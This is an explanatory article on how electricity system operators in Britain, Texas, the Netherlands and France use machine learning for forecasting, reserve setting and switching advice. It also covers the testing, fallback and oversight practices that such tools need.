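# Machine learning in the running of electricity grids and other critical infrastructure: how mature the engineering is and what happens when use outpaces it

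## How a grid is run and where machine learning enters

An electricity grid connects power stations, lines, transformers and customers so closely that a problem in one place affects the others almost at once. According to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) from FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto. A system operator keeps the network in balance and within its limits, minute by minute. Great Britain has one, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the national transmission grid from a control centre but owns none of the lines. In the United States, about a hundred balancing authorities share the work with other bodies.

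System operators have begun to use machine learning for parts of this job. Machine learning is software whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing out as rules. Some systems forecast demand or wind, others propose changes to the network, and engineers are working on systems that would issue instructions themselves. People disagree about whether the engineering around these systems (the tests, backup methods and records of failures) is mature enough for how operators use them. The same doubt applies to other critical infrastructure.

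### What the operator has to hold steady

Running a grid is hard for two reasons. Storing electricity in bulk is still expensive, so power stations must generate most of it at the moment customers use it. Alternating current also spreads over every available path, in proportions set by the physical properties of the network, so operators cannot steer it the way a valve steers water.

A grid's frequency shows whether generation matches demand. Alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz) in Britain and 60 in the United States, and the big generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls; a surplus speeds them up. Small changes in frequency are constant and harmless, but a deep fall can damage turbine blades, and automatic switches may disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

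Voltage is managed more locally. It depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so the operator has to find it close to where the voltage is falling. Too little can make the voltage collapse, and too much can make current arc across insulation. Each line also has a thermal limit, because current heats the wire, which stretches and may sag into a tree.

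The grid must also stay within these limits after the loss of any single major component, which is known as the N-1 rule. Suppose two identical lines run side by side and each can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). Under the N-1 rule they may carry only about 1,000 MW between them, because if one trips, the other picks up its load at once. Short-term emergency ratings allow somewhat more. Much of a grid's capacity is therefore deliberately left unused on an ordinary day. After a real loss, the operator must prepare the grid for the next one within 30 minutes at most, according to FERC.

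The same thinking applies to reserve, the generation or flexible demand that an operator keeps ready to cover forecast errors and sudden losses. According to NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?*, the British security standard bases the size of this backup on the largest single infeed on the system. Some of it, which NESO calls response, starts automatically when the grid's frequency changes. Control room staff dispatch the rest manually.

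The supplier EDF gives an example in which the Viking Link, a cable from Denmark, trips and leaves a gap of 1,400 MW. Half an hour later, the fast automatic providers have reached the end of their contracted time and slower reserve fills the whole gap. The control room then works to bring that slower reserve back to zero output, because reserve that is already running cannot cover a second loss.

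### One day, from forecast to relay

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), a report from a US national laboratory, describes studies that begin up to twelve months before a given day of grid operation. Later studies cover planned outages up to 45 days ahead, and then the coming week. Engineers use these studies to set the limits within which the control room must stay.

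On Monday the forecasters estimate Tuesday's demand, wind and sunshine. NESO cannot see the wind and solar plants inside local networks, which appear only as lower demand, so it has to forecast their output too. Its staff also judge whether families will go out on a sunny bank holiday and how a football final will affect demand. Market trading and the operator's own scheduling then determine which power stations will run. Engineers test the result with a power-flow calculation, which uses physics to compute voltages and line loadings for a given state of the grid. They repeat the calculation with components missing.

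In Britain, market trading ends an hour before delivery, when generators' plans become final. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) calls this gate closure. After that, NESO buys adjustments, paying some plants to produce more and arranging for others to produce less. It chooses the cheapest option that stays within the limits on voltage, stability and line loading.

Control room operators see all this through two layers of software. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects measurements from the field and sends back commands, such as opening a circuit breaker. The energy management system is a set of programs that analyze those measurements. One of them, the state estimator, calculates the most likely current state of the whole grid, filling in values for meters that have failed. Contingency analysis uses that estimate to compute what would overload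 if any one component were lost. Alarms alert operators when a limit is breached. The North American standards require an assessment of this kind at least every 30 minutes.

All of this software has flaws, and a fair comparison with machine learning has to include them. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that engineers usually set limits with one model of the network while the control room checks them with another. The analysis of a 2011 outage in Arizona and Southern California showed that differences between the models can produce conflicting results. A major disturbance can also set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, so many that they are almost useless to operators.

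Control on a timescale of seconds or less is automatic. A program called automatic generation control adjusts the output of generators from a central point to hold the frequency. A governor on each turbine acts faster, sensing the shaft speed and changing the steam supply in a fraction of a second, while the momentum of the spinning machines immediately resists changes in frequency. Protection relays are the last and fastest layer of control. A relay measures current and voltage on the equipment it protects and, when it detects a fault such as a short circuit, trips a breaker in tens of milliseconds, before the operator knows about the fault.

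### Machine learning on this timeline

In 2021, Cassiadoro and colleagues knew of very little machine-learning research that anyone had validated and deployed on a live grid. Since then, machine learning has been adopted mostly for the slower tasks in daily grid operation. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas system operator, describes two main roles for it, improving forecasts and giving operators recommendations in real time. ISON's *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024), from a network of system operators, likewise describes AI as decision support and covers research into faster contingency analysis and into rearranging the network to relieve overloaded lines.

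ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, catalogues uses of AI in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Dutch and German operator TenneT has a tool that proposes switching actions a day ahead, the Czech operator ČEPS predicts transmission losses and looks for errors in its network model, and the French and Austrian operators have chatbots for technical or legal documents. Dispatch, the step where instructions go out to generators, comes later in the day, and NESO plans to use AI for it. Ahmadi's *Volta programme* describes that work as "AI-powered dispatch of renewables". ENTSO-E's catalogue also cites research on using deep learning to detect faults on lines, a job done by relays.

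The closer to real time a system is used, the less time there is to catch a mistake. But lead time is only a rough guide to risk, and it matters less than the system's authority, meaning what happens to its output.

| Authority | What happens to the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | People or other programs take it as one input to a decision | A forecast of tomorrow's wind |
| Advice | A person accepts or rejects a specific proposed action | TenneT's switching tool, which ENTSO-E calls supportive and not full automation |
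| Action within fixed limits | Equipment carries it out without approval, inside bounds that separate rules enforce | A controller that may move a voltage setting only within a narrow band |
| Unrestricted action | Equipment carries it out, and nothing independent bounds it | None among the operators' own applications in ENTSO-E's catalogue |

An advisory system gives information or advice, and a person must accept its output before anything happens on the grid. A closed-loop system acts without a person approving each action. Governors, relays and automatic generation control have always worked in closed loops. An engineer can state in a sentence what a simple overcurrent relay will do (trip above this current, after this delay) and check it on a bench, but cannot state in a sentence what a neural network with thousands of fitted parameters will do.

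A system can have more authority than its place in the ranking suggests. If another program uses a forecast to set the night's reserve requirement and nobody checks the result, the forecast in effect decides how much protection the grid has. Advisory tools can also gain authority over time, because an operator's right to refuse a proposal is a weaker safeguard after they have accepted the last two hundred than it was on the first day. Cassiadoro and colleagues describe two ways a control-room tool can go wrong: it raises false alarms until operators switch it off, or operators come to trust it and then take a costly, unnecessary action on its advice. They regard the second as worse.

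### Why the worst hours count

Developers usually report how accurate a forecast is on average, which can be badly misleading for a grid. In an invented example, forecast A is wrong by 300 MW in each of 1,000 hours, while forecast B is wrong by 100 MW in 990 of those hours and by 3,000 MW in the other ten. B's average error is 129 MW, less than half of A's. But on a grid that holds 1,400 MW of reserve, A would never exhaust the reserve, while B would do so ten times, and each time customers might lose power. Even the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, is almost the same for both (300 MW for A, 316 MW for B).

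The N-1 rule likewise applies at every moment, so a good year does not make up for a bad evening. In February 2021, extreme cold knocked out power plants across Texas and neighbouring states, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, according to FERC. Watt-Logic's blog post *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026) describes a far smaller case, in which British grid frequency repeatedly dropped below the operational limit of 49.8 hertz on the evening of 23 June 2026. Steady frequency that morning would not make up for those drops. The post relies on coarse 15-second data and its author is a critic of NESO's decisions, so it is much weaker evidence than an official finding.

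Learned systems also have the least data on bad hours. Historical records consist almost entirely of normal operation, and Cassiadoro and colleagues list this imbalance, along with the shortage of realistic data on rare events, among the reasons that so much research had failed to reach control rooms. NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* warns that difficult conditions increasingly bring several problems at once, and that fixing one can often make another worse. A model's training data may include low wind and a failed cable, but not both together on a night when voltage was already hard to hold. This is an example of distribution shift, in which live data come to differ from the training data, and on a grid it tends to happen when the operator most needs the model's answer.

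### What engineering discipline means

NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, borrows traits from the study of high-reliability organisations, including a reluctance to simplify, deference to expertise and sensitivity to operations. These are sound habits, but they are hard for an outsider to check. The following seven marks of discipline are easier to check because each leaves some record, and control rooms already apply several of them to conventional tools and procedures.

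1. Written requirements. Before anyone tests the system, a document states what it must do, under which grid conditions, how large an error is tolerable, and when staff must not use it.

2. Independent testing. Someone other than the developer checks the system against those requirements, bad hours included. This normally involves shadow running, in which the system works on live data while staff record its output and do not use it. New control-room tools can take many years to pass from testing into use, by Cassiadoro and colleagues' account.

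3. Change control. Each new version has a record, a reason and an approval. NESO's *Balancing Principles Statement* (2026), the rulebook for choosing balancing actions, opens with a log that runs from version 1.0 in March 2001 to version 27 in April 2026, and the regulator approves the document. A learned model needs at least this much, since retraining can alter its behaviour without anyone touching a line of code.

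4. Monitoring. After launch, named people compare the output with what really happened and look for distribution shift. A test passed two winters ago covers the grid of two winters ago.

5. A rehearsed fallback. A fallback is the simpler method or safe state that takes over when the system fails or someone switches it off. Automatic generation control already has one: it commonly suspends itself when a measurement goes bad, and operators then dispatch generators by hand. The rehearsal matters as much as the method, because people lose skills that they never practise.

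6. Incident reporting. If a US transmission operator relies on a tool for its half-hourly assessments and the tool is down for more than 30 minutes, the operator may have to report itself to NERC, the body that enforces the North American reliability standards. NESO undertakes to report significant departures from its balancing principles to the regulator, and aims to do so within 28 days of a request.

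7. Trained staff. NERC's training standard obliges operators to list the tasks on which reliability depends and to verify that their people can perform each one. Some of these tasks are so rare that a person may go a whole career without doing them for real, and must still be able to.

How fully a system must meet each mark depends on its authority. If a wind forecast is wrong by a few hundred megawatts, reserve absorbs the error and a forecaster can correct the next run. A closed-loop voltage controller may act too quickly for anyone to step in, so its limits and fallback have to work the first time. Other industries grade this formally with safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

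## Forecasting and reserve setting in Great Britain

NESO uses machine learning for two linked jobs. One system forecasts Great Britain's solar generation over the next day and a half, and the other, Dynamic Reserve Setting, recommends how much reserve to hold. Neither job involves sending instructions to power stations. Both systems began as research projects in 2021, when NESO was called National Grid ESO.

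### The solar forecast

Because NESO sees most solar output only as lower demand, cloud moving over a sunny region appears as a rise in demand that the control room has to cover. Ordinary weather forecasts predict the next hour poorly because they update only every few hours.

National Grid ESO (2021) announced a project on this problem with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit start-up co-founded by Jack Kelly, a former researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Their forecast is now called Quartz Solar. NESO's final report on the project, *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026), lists the forecast's four original inputs: Met Office weather forecasts, satellite images, live readings from individual solar installations, and live estimates of solar output at each grid supply point, where the national grid feeds a local network. The developers later added European weather data.

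Quartz combines two models. For the first six hours, it uses PVNet, a neural network adapted from a design for finding patterns in images. PVNet predicts the output at each supply point and adds up the results. Beyond eight hours, Quartz uses gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. These predict the national total directly. Between six and eight hours, Quartz blends the two forecasts.

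The developers built a separate national model partly because the regional estimates of solar output did not add up to the national estimate. Nobody meters every panel, so the "actual" output they score the forecast against is also an estimate.

The forecast falls under "information" in the earlier table. Control room engineers see it on a web page, which shows both a single figure and a range of likely outcomes. It was on one of the control room's large screens for more than two years, and engineers consulted it daily.

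The developers trained the early versions on data from 2020 and tested them on data from 2021. For forecasts up to two hours ahead, NESO's existing method had an average error of 650 MW, compared with 233 MW for the best model from the first phase and 190 MW for a later one. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes Quartz as 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools, which matches the ratio of 650 to 233. In a later comparison in NESO's final report, for forecasts up to eight hours ahead, Quartz was about 40% more accurate than two forecasts then in use. If that means its errors were 40% smaller, the other forecasts' errors were about 1.7 times as large as Quartz's.

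The most useful result for a control room is that large errors were less frequent with Quartz. Errors of 1,000 MW occurred on 5% of days (about 18 a year), compared with 23% (about 84 a year) with NESO's earlier forecast.

The financial claims are weaker. Open Climate Fix says the forecast avoids at least £30 million of costs a year, and pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) attributes the saving to holding less reserve, but NESO's final report gives the figure as "up to" £30 million. NESO's figure depends on tests with past data, in which feeding Quartz forecasts into Dynamic Reserve Setting lowered the recommended reserve by up to 96 MW per half-hour. NESO also estimates a saving of over £40 million from better demand forecasts, using a rule of thumb for what each megawatt of error costs.

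Neither figure comes from comparing balancing costs before and after, although the project's success criteria included a measured change in those costs. NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026) puts total balancing costs for the year to March 2026 at £3,093 million, 14% more than the year before, mainly because of limits on the network. A £30 million saving is about 1% of that total, so a before-and-after comparison could easily miss it among the other changes.

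Some of the problems the developers record came from software rather than the weather. Small pieces of code broke on a leap year, and another bug produced different results on a local machine with several processors than on a cloud machine with one. By the end of the project the service was available more than 99.5% of the time. That still allows up to 44 hours of downtime a year, so engineers need another forecast to fall back on.

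Quartz was live by November 2025, and NESO now treats it as a routine service. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* says Quartz also informs decisions about reserve. In research, running the model on many alternative weather forecasts reduced large errors by up to 12%, but the control room does not yet use this method, and NESO wants more work on how to choose and weight the forecasts.

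In the year to March 2026, NESO beat its benchmark for wind forecasting but missed its benchmark for demand forecasting. It attributes the miss to its staff having concentrated on new machine-learning models for demand, which then ran late. NESO expected the first of two models to be ready by the end of June 2026 and plans to run them side by side.

### Why a more accurate forecast can lead to too little reserve

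A forecast with a low average error can still miss by enough to exhaust the reserve, as the earlier comparison of two invented forecasts showed. A second invented example shows how much extra reserve such misses can require.

If a forecast's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 400 MW, covering 99.9% of half-hours requires 3.09 standard deviations of reserve, or 1,236 MW. That reserve would fall short in about 18 of the 17,520 half-hours in a year.

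If the standard deviation is still 400 MW but the errors follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the curve has a taller peak and much longer tails, so most errors are smaller and a few are huge. The basic form of this distribution has a standard deviation of √3, so one unit corresponds to 400/√3, or 231 MW. The 1,236 MW reserve is then 5.35 units from the centre, and errors exceed it in about 0.64% of half-hours, or some 112 a year. Covering 99.9% of half-hours would require about 2,360 MW of reserve, which is 10.2 units from the centre.

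| | Normal errors | Student t errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 400 MW | 400 MW |
| Average size of error | 319 MW | 255 MW |
| Half-hours a year when 1,236 MW is too little | 18 | 112 |
| Reserve needed to cover 99.9% of half-hours | 1,236 MW | about 2,360 MW |

The average error moves in the wrong direction, falling by 20% when the second forecast replaces the first. A team could report this as an improvement, and it would match the target NESO set for average error when it extended the solar project. If planners then assumed a normal distribution and calculated the reserve from the new average error, they would cut the reserve from 1,236 MW to 986 MW. That would be too little in about 1.2% of half-hours, or more than 200 a year.

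Three degrees of freedom is a severe case, and large errors fell sharply in the Quartz results. But the example shows why large errors were worth measuring separately, and why an operator should estimate the tail of the errors from data before it reduces reserve because forecasts have become more accurate.

### Dynamic Reserve Setting

Under NESO's older method, staff used three years of past data to produce lookup tables for setting reserve. They did this twice a year, when the clocks changed, for the coming season. According to ESO's slides for market participants (2024), the basic upward reserve varied only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends, with a separate allowance for wind. The tables did not account for most of what forecasters knew about a given day.

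The replacement came from a £400,000 project with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, which ran from May 2021 to March 2024, according to NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting*. *Dynamic Reserve Setting* (Evans, Kalair and colleagues, 2022) describes how the consultancy built it. The consultancy first had to work out how much reserve the grid had actually needed in each half-hour since January 2018. It did this by adding up the differences from the plan: higher demand, less wind, less power arriving through undersea cables, and power stations with less spare capacity than expected. This data work took two thirds of the project's time.

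They then trained gradient-boosted trees to predict a high percentile of that total, whereas an ordinary forecast estimates the middle of the possible outcomes. For the 99.7th percentile, training penalizes each megawatt of shortfall with a weight of 0.997 and each megawatt of excess with a weight of 0.003. The penalty for a shortfall is therefore about 332 times the penalty for an equal excess, and the average penalty is lowest when the forecast is at the level that the real total exceeds 0.3% of the time. The method does not assume a bell curve, so it avoids the mistake in the worked example.

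The inputs include the average wind forecast and how much it varies across the country, expected output from small wind and solar plants, the previous day's demand, the time of day and bank holidays. Each level of risk has 24 models, one for each lead time from 1 to 24 hours. By 11 am they must produce a recommendation for every half-hour from 5 am the next day.

Control room engineers also get an explanation of each number the model recommends. For 6.30 pm on 2 June 2021, the model started from a baseline of 3,553 MW. The forecast for small wind plants added 473 MW and the time of day removed 114 MW. After smaller adjustments, the recommendation was 3,995 MW. The developers calculate these contributions with SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a result among the inputs that produced it. This shows how the model reached its recommendation, but the recommendation can still be wrong.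 National Grid ESO's *Network Innovation Allowance Project Completion Report* says that control room engineers cannot work with models whose results come without justification, and that they responded very positively to these explanations.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with the old method, using predictions made four hours ahead at the 99.7% level.

| | Old method | Dynamic Reserve Setting |
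|---|---|---|
| Half-hours with too little reserve | 2.66% | 0.43% |
| Average shortfall | 744 MW | 397 MW |
| Largest shortfall | 4,406 MW | 1,490 MW |
| Average reserve recommended | 3,536 MW | 3,546 MW |

On these figures, the model allocated almost the same amount of reserve but chose the hours better. Evans and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the comparison is not like for like. They changed the definition of the error that reserve must cover, so success is measured against a different target in each column. They also chose their test days at random from the whole period, so the model could learn from a Monday and a Wednesday before being tested on the Tuesday between them. The old method had to set its tables before the season began.

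The developers also compared their models with a single constant level of reserve. The constant level fell short slightly less often, but it required more reserve on average and did worse on the penalty used in training. The 0.43% rate was also above the model's target of 0.3%.

The developers describe that target as a risk of 1 in 365. This applies to each half-hour, so it allows shortfalls in 48 half-hours a year, though it could be misread as one day a year. NESO defines its risk tolerance by events, which can each last several half-hours. Evans and colleagues left NESO to choose the percentile that matched its tolerance.

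NESO introduced the system in stages. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes a plan to run the system alongside the existing tool for up to a year. NESO also planned to use the recommendations in a new day-ahead auction for reserve, which opened in March 2024. The auction volume was to start at a fixed 400 MW in each direction, then follow a fixed daily profile, and only later change with the model's output. This allowed time to find problems before the model's output determined how much reserve NESO bought.

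While working on a regional version, NESO described the national model as already in use and successful. NESO says the model has saved hundreds of megawatts of reserve per half-hour compared with the old method. NESO's *Regional Reserve (DRS)* lists the £700,000 regional project as complete in January 2026. The project was meant to estimate how much reserve each part of the country needs, since reserve in Scotland is little help to England if the lines between them are full.

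The claimed saving is hard to reconcile with the 2022 test, in which average reserve hardly changed. Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* also claims a possible saving of over 300 MW per half-hour. Both accounts could be right, because an operator with a better model can keep the same reserve and have fewer shortfalls, or hold less reserve and accept more shortfalls, though it cannot get the full benefit of both. A saving in megawatts should therefore be reported with a shortfall rate measured in live operation, which NESO's account does not include.

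### How this compares with Texas

In its 2025 white paper, ERCOT lists two forecasting tools already in use. One predicts how much energy the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts consumption by large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their use quickly. Both tools average the results of several models and forecast up to a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market prices. It had been checking prices with fixed rules, which could leave a problem undetected for more than six months.

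ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, lists reserve setting only as a potential use of machine learning. It calculates its reserve needs once a year, which according to the white paper could at times underestimate what the grid requires. Britain was ahead of Texas in using machine learning to set reserves, but it is not the only country to do so. *Dynamic reserve data driven and market based uncertainty management for grid operations* (2026) describes how MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, uses learned forecasts of uncertainty to set reserve requirements in its markets.

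The two operators also face different limits on where software can run. Quartz's developers built it on Amazon's cloud service. ERCOT says North American security standards may need new definitions before it can properly use cloud computing for sensitive systems.

ERCOT's published results show how a weekly average can hide large errors at particular hours. In a typical week, the forecast for large flexible loads had an average error of 6.6%, or 185 MW, but between 4 pm and 7 pm the error was 16%, or 449 MW. The battery forecast was slightly more accurate in those hours than over the whole week. An operator who saw only the weekly figures would wrongly think the two forecasts were about equally reliable between 4 pm and 7 pm.

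### When past data stop matching the grid

Distribution shift can be gradual. Suppose developers train a demand model when local networks contain 15,000 MW of solar panels, and two years later there are 18,000 MW. On a bright afternoon when the panels produce 60% of their capacity, the added panels reduce the demand visible to the operator by a further 1,800 MW. The model's training data include equally sunny days, but sunshine reduced demand less on those days. NESO's *NIA Project Registration and PEA Document* for the reserve project gives this kind of unmetered generation as one reason to expect growing uncertainty about demand.

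Demand patterns can also change suddenly. The 2020 lockdowns changed when people got up, where they worked and which businesses were open, so a model that had learned the usual weekday pattern could become inaccurate within a week.

Evans and colleagues found that shortfalls under the old method of setting reserve became more common between 2018 and 2021, but they did not separate the effect of the lockdowns from that of other changes on the grid. The new model's performance stayed steady over the same years. This does not reliably show that it copes better with change, because the test days were chosen at random and the model had already trained on days from every part of the period, including the lockdowns. It would be fairer to train the model on data up to the end of 2019 and test it on 2020. The solar project's developers came closer to this by training on one year and testing on the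 next.

The usual response is to retrain the model on newer data. ERCOT retrains its models for battery and flexible-load forecasts at the start of every day, using only the previous 240 hours of data. This lets the models adapt quickly, but if those ten days were mild, the data include no examples of ice-storm conditions. ERCOT uses an additional neural network for some extreme weather.

This approach would not work for reserve because ten days contain only 480 half-hours, and normally only one or two of them would exceed the 99.7% level, far too few to learn from. A longer history includes more rare events, but also more days when the grid was different from today's. Retraining can also do harm if developers add months of lockdown data and the model then applies lockdown patterns to a normal year.

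Operators can also check whether shortfalls occur as often as the chosen percentile implies. With a target of 1 in 365 half-hours, NESO should see about four shortfalls a month. A method that fell short in 2.66% of half-hours, as the old one did, would produce more than one a day, and the problem would be obvious within a week or two. A rate of 0.43% would produce about six a month, which could easily be chance, especially as shortfalls tend to come in clusters. Checking a lower percentile as well gives an earlier warning because there are more cases to count, but it can miss a problem if extreme errors get worse while ordinary ones stay the same.

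The last safeguard is a person with information that the model lacks. The Smith Institute's dashboard lets users change the recommended reserve and see how this alters the risk. This is useful when the model is working well and an engineer wants to be more cautious. During a distribution shift, however, the displayed risk comes from the same model that no longer matches the grid, so it may look lower than it is. Manipulated inputs could cause the same error.

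Fixed limits offer some protection even when the model is wrong. ESO told market participants that Dynamic Reserve Setting would recommend between 400 and 4,000 MW. If separate software enforces that range, a fault cannot reduce the reserve to nothing. But the recommendation for that June evening in 2021 was 3,995 MW, and if the later version measures reserve in the same way, the upper limit could prevent the model from recommending enough reserve on a much worse day. An engineer would then have to notice and order more, which is harder to rely on after months of accepting the model's numbers.

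## Switching advice for operators in the Netherlands and France

Reserve covers a shortage of power, but a grid can have enough power and still lack the capacity to carry it to customers. Engineers call this congestion. It occurs when the flow on a line or transformer exceeds its limit or breaks the N-1 rule. System operators often respond by paying generators to change their output, which is called redispatch. *Identification of Technical Design Constraints and Considerations for Transmission Grid Expansion Planning* (2025) puts the cost of congestion in Germany at about €2.77 billion for 2024.

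Control room staff can sometimes relieve an overload at almost no cost by changing how lines connect inside a substation. The system operators TenneT, in the Netherlands, and RTE, in France, have supported work on software that finds such changes. This software falls under "advice" in the earlier table of authority.

### How switching relieves an overloaded line

In a substation, lines, transformers and generators connect to heavy conductors called busbars. Many substations have two busbars joined by a switch called a coupler. When the coupler is closed, the two busbars act as one electrical point. When it is open, power that arrives on one busbar can leave only by the lines on that busbar.

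Suppose two wind farms each send 450 MW into a substation, and two lines with a limit of 500 MW each carry the power to the same city. If one line has half the impedance (opposition to the flow of current) of the other, it takes twice the power. It carries 600 MW, 20% over its limit, while the other carries 300 MW. If staff put one wind farm and one line on each busbar and open the coupler, each line carries 450 MW, and nobody has to pay the wind farms to change their output.

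This arrangement has less redundancy, because losing either line now cuts off a wind farm. A real tool would search for one that leaves at least two lines on each busbar.

Finding a good arrangement is hard because there are so many. A substation with ten elements, each of which can connect to either of two busbars, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Swapping the two busbars gives the same circuit, so only 512 of these are different. Ten such substations have 512¹⁰ arrangements, about 10²⁷. A computer that tested a billion a second would need about 39 billion years to test them all for one hour of the day, without testing what happens when equipment fails.

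Control room staff therefore rely on experience and a few familiar changes. According to NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, manual methods become more difficult once staff combine two or three actions. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (Bastianel, Ergun and Roald, 2026) considers a full search in real time impractical and proposes identifying a small set of valuable arrangements in advance.

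### How GridOptions builds a plan

TenneT's GridOptions tool runs on the evening before the day its advice covers, when an hour of computing time is acceptable. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. The area has cheap land and a growing number of solar parks. The tool works in six steps.

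1. It lists the possible arrangements with at most three couplers open. It drops any that leave fewer than two lines on a busbar, or in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

2. For each remaining arrangement and each hour, it calculates the load on every line, first with everything in service and then after each single loss. It uses the DC approximation, a fast power-flow calculation that ignores voltage changes, reactive power and losses.

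3. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, then adds others for the hours with the fewest choices. The developers call this "Tetris selection".

4. It joins arrangements into plans for the whole day. Each change from one hour to the next has a cost that combines line loading, the amount of switching and the number of open couplers. A shortest-path algorithm, like the one in a satnav, finds the cheapest route through the day. The tool repeats this with many random weightings of the costs, which produces plans with different trade-offs.

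5. It groups similar plans and picks representatives, usually 20 to 30.

6. It runs a full power-flow calculation (known as AC) on these plans, again with every single loss. For this step it uses PowerFactory, the commercial program that TenneT already relies on in daily operations.

A table shows, for each plan and hour, the highest line loading, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red cells mark high loadings. One plan keeps all couplers closed all day, and operators prefer it whenever it works. They can open any other plan to see the loading of each line and the position of each switch. If they choose one, they arrange the switching themselves, partly by telephone.

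None of the six steps uses machine learning, because the developers wrote the search rules themselves. ENTSO-E lists GridOptions under AI and its developers call it AI-based, but they mention machine learning only as a future way to speed it up. GridOptions therefore provides evidence about how operators handle computed advice, but almost no evidence about how reliable advice from machine learning is.

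### What TenneT has reported

The developers found that fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In one example, switching two substations in the morning relieved several hours of congestion. The developers left a fuller analysis of many congested days to a later article and did not estimate how much redispatch the tool had avoided.

The first deployment was also much simpler than the full method. Computing new plans every day took too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT instead gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with them. Each day the tool ran only the full power-flow calculation on these plans and displayed the results.

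Use was still limited in 2025. For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) spent two half-shifts observing a TenneT control room. Operators compared GridOptions' suggestions with their own judgement, and Koster describes the tool as at an early stage of development. The forecasts behind such suggestions ran only every one to three hours and often disagreed with live conditions. While Koster was there, an overload occurred that no forecast had predicted. A senior operator isolated part of the grid by hand, a "quick and dirty" fix that temporarily left the grid at greater risk, and then had to search several separate systems for the cause.

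TenneT's researchers have since found a better way to search. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) studied one very congested day, with 252,094 possible arrangements of part of the Dutch grid. Choosing an arrangement separately for each hour would allow more than 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. But operators do not want to switch every hour, so the researchers divided the day into blocks of consecutive hours that keep the same arrangement. With five changes, for example, there are only 33,649 ways to divide 24 hours. Once the line loadings had been calculated, this method found every best trade-off between the objectives in under three minutes.

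With all couplers closed, a single failure would have overloaded a line in nearly every hour, by up to 44%. The best plan kept the highest loading to about 80% of the limit, but it required five changes and never returned to the standard arrangement. Other plans avoided overloads with a single change. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves plans by repeatedly mixing and altering them, ran for 30 minutes without finding a plan that avoided overloads. The results cover only one day and rely on the DC approximation, and the researchers did not compare their method with GridOptions.

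Other system operators are at a similar stage. NESO counted 13 operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that were using partly developed tools of this kind. The Belgian and German company Elia Group has published the code for its tool, which also searches with the DC approximation and checks the results with a full calculation before proposing them to operators.

### RTE's simulator and competitions

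RTE tried to attract machine-learning researchers to the problem. It was particularly interested in reinforcement learning, in which software called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that RTE built a simulator, Grid2Op, because an agent cannot practise on a live grid. RTE then launched a series of competitions called "Learning to Run a Power Network". An agent had to keep a simulated grid running in five-minute steps, and a collapse ended the run.

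The first competition, in 2019, used a small network with 20 lines and 5 generators. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the winning agent learned first by imitation and then by trial and error. The 2020 competition had a much larger network and an automated opponent that cut heavily loaded lines. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that the winning team, from the Chinese company Baidu, had no expertise in power systems.

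*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) notes that four of the top five entries in each of the two tracks in 2020 combined a learned model with simulation of the possible actions. The top five also included an agent that used no learning and simulated actions from a list prepared in advance.

In 2022 the network had 186 lines and more than 70,000 possible substation switching actions, according to *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025). The winner adapted AlphaZero, a method known from chess and Go that uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search to examine their consequences. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) also describes a demonstration assistant that uses the search to generate proposed actions and an N-1 analysis to check them, while a human operator decides.

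These agents were not ready for a control room. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best agents at the time failed more than 30% of the test scenarios. Agents also coped with the huge number of possible actions by ignoring most of them, as *State and Action Factorization in Power Grids* (2024) notes. They reacted to trouble as it arose, whereas real operators try to deal with most congestion in advance. Some of the research is still on a small scale. For example, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) tests its AlphaZero-inspired agent on a network of 14 substations.

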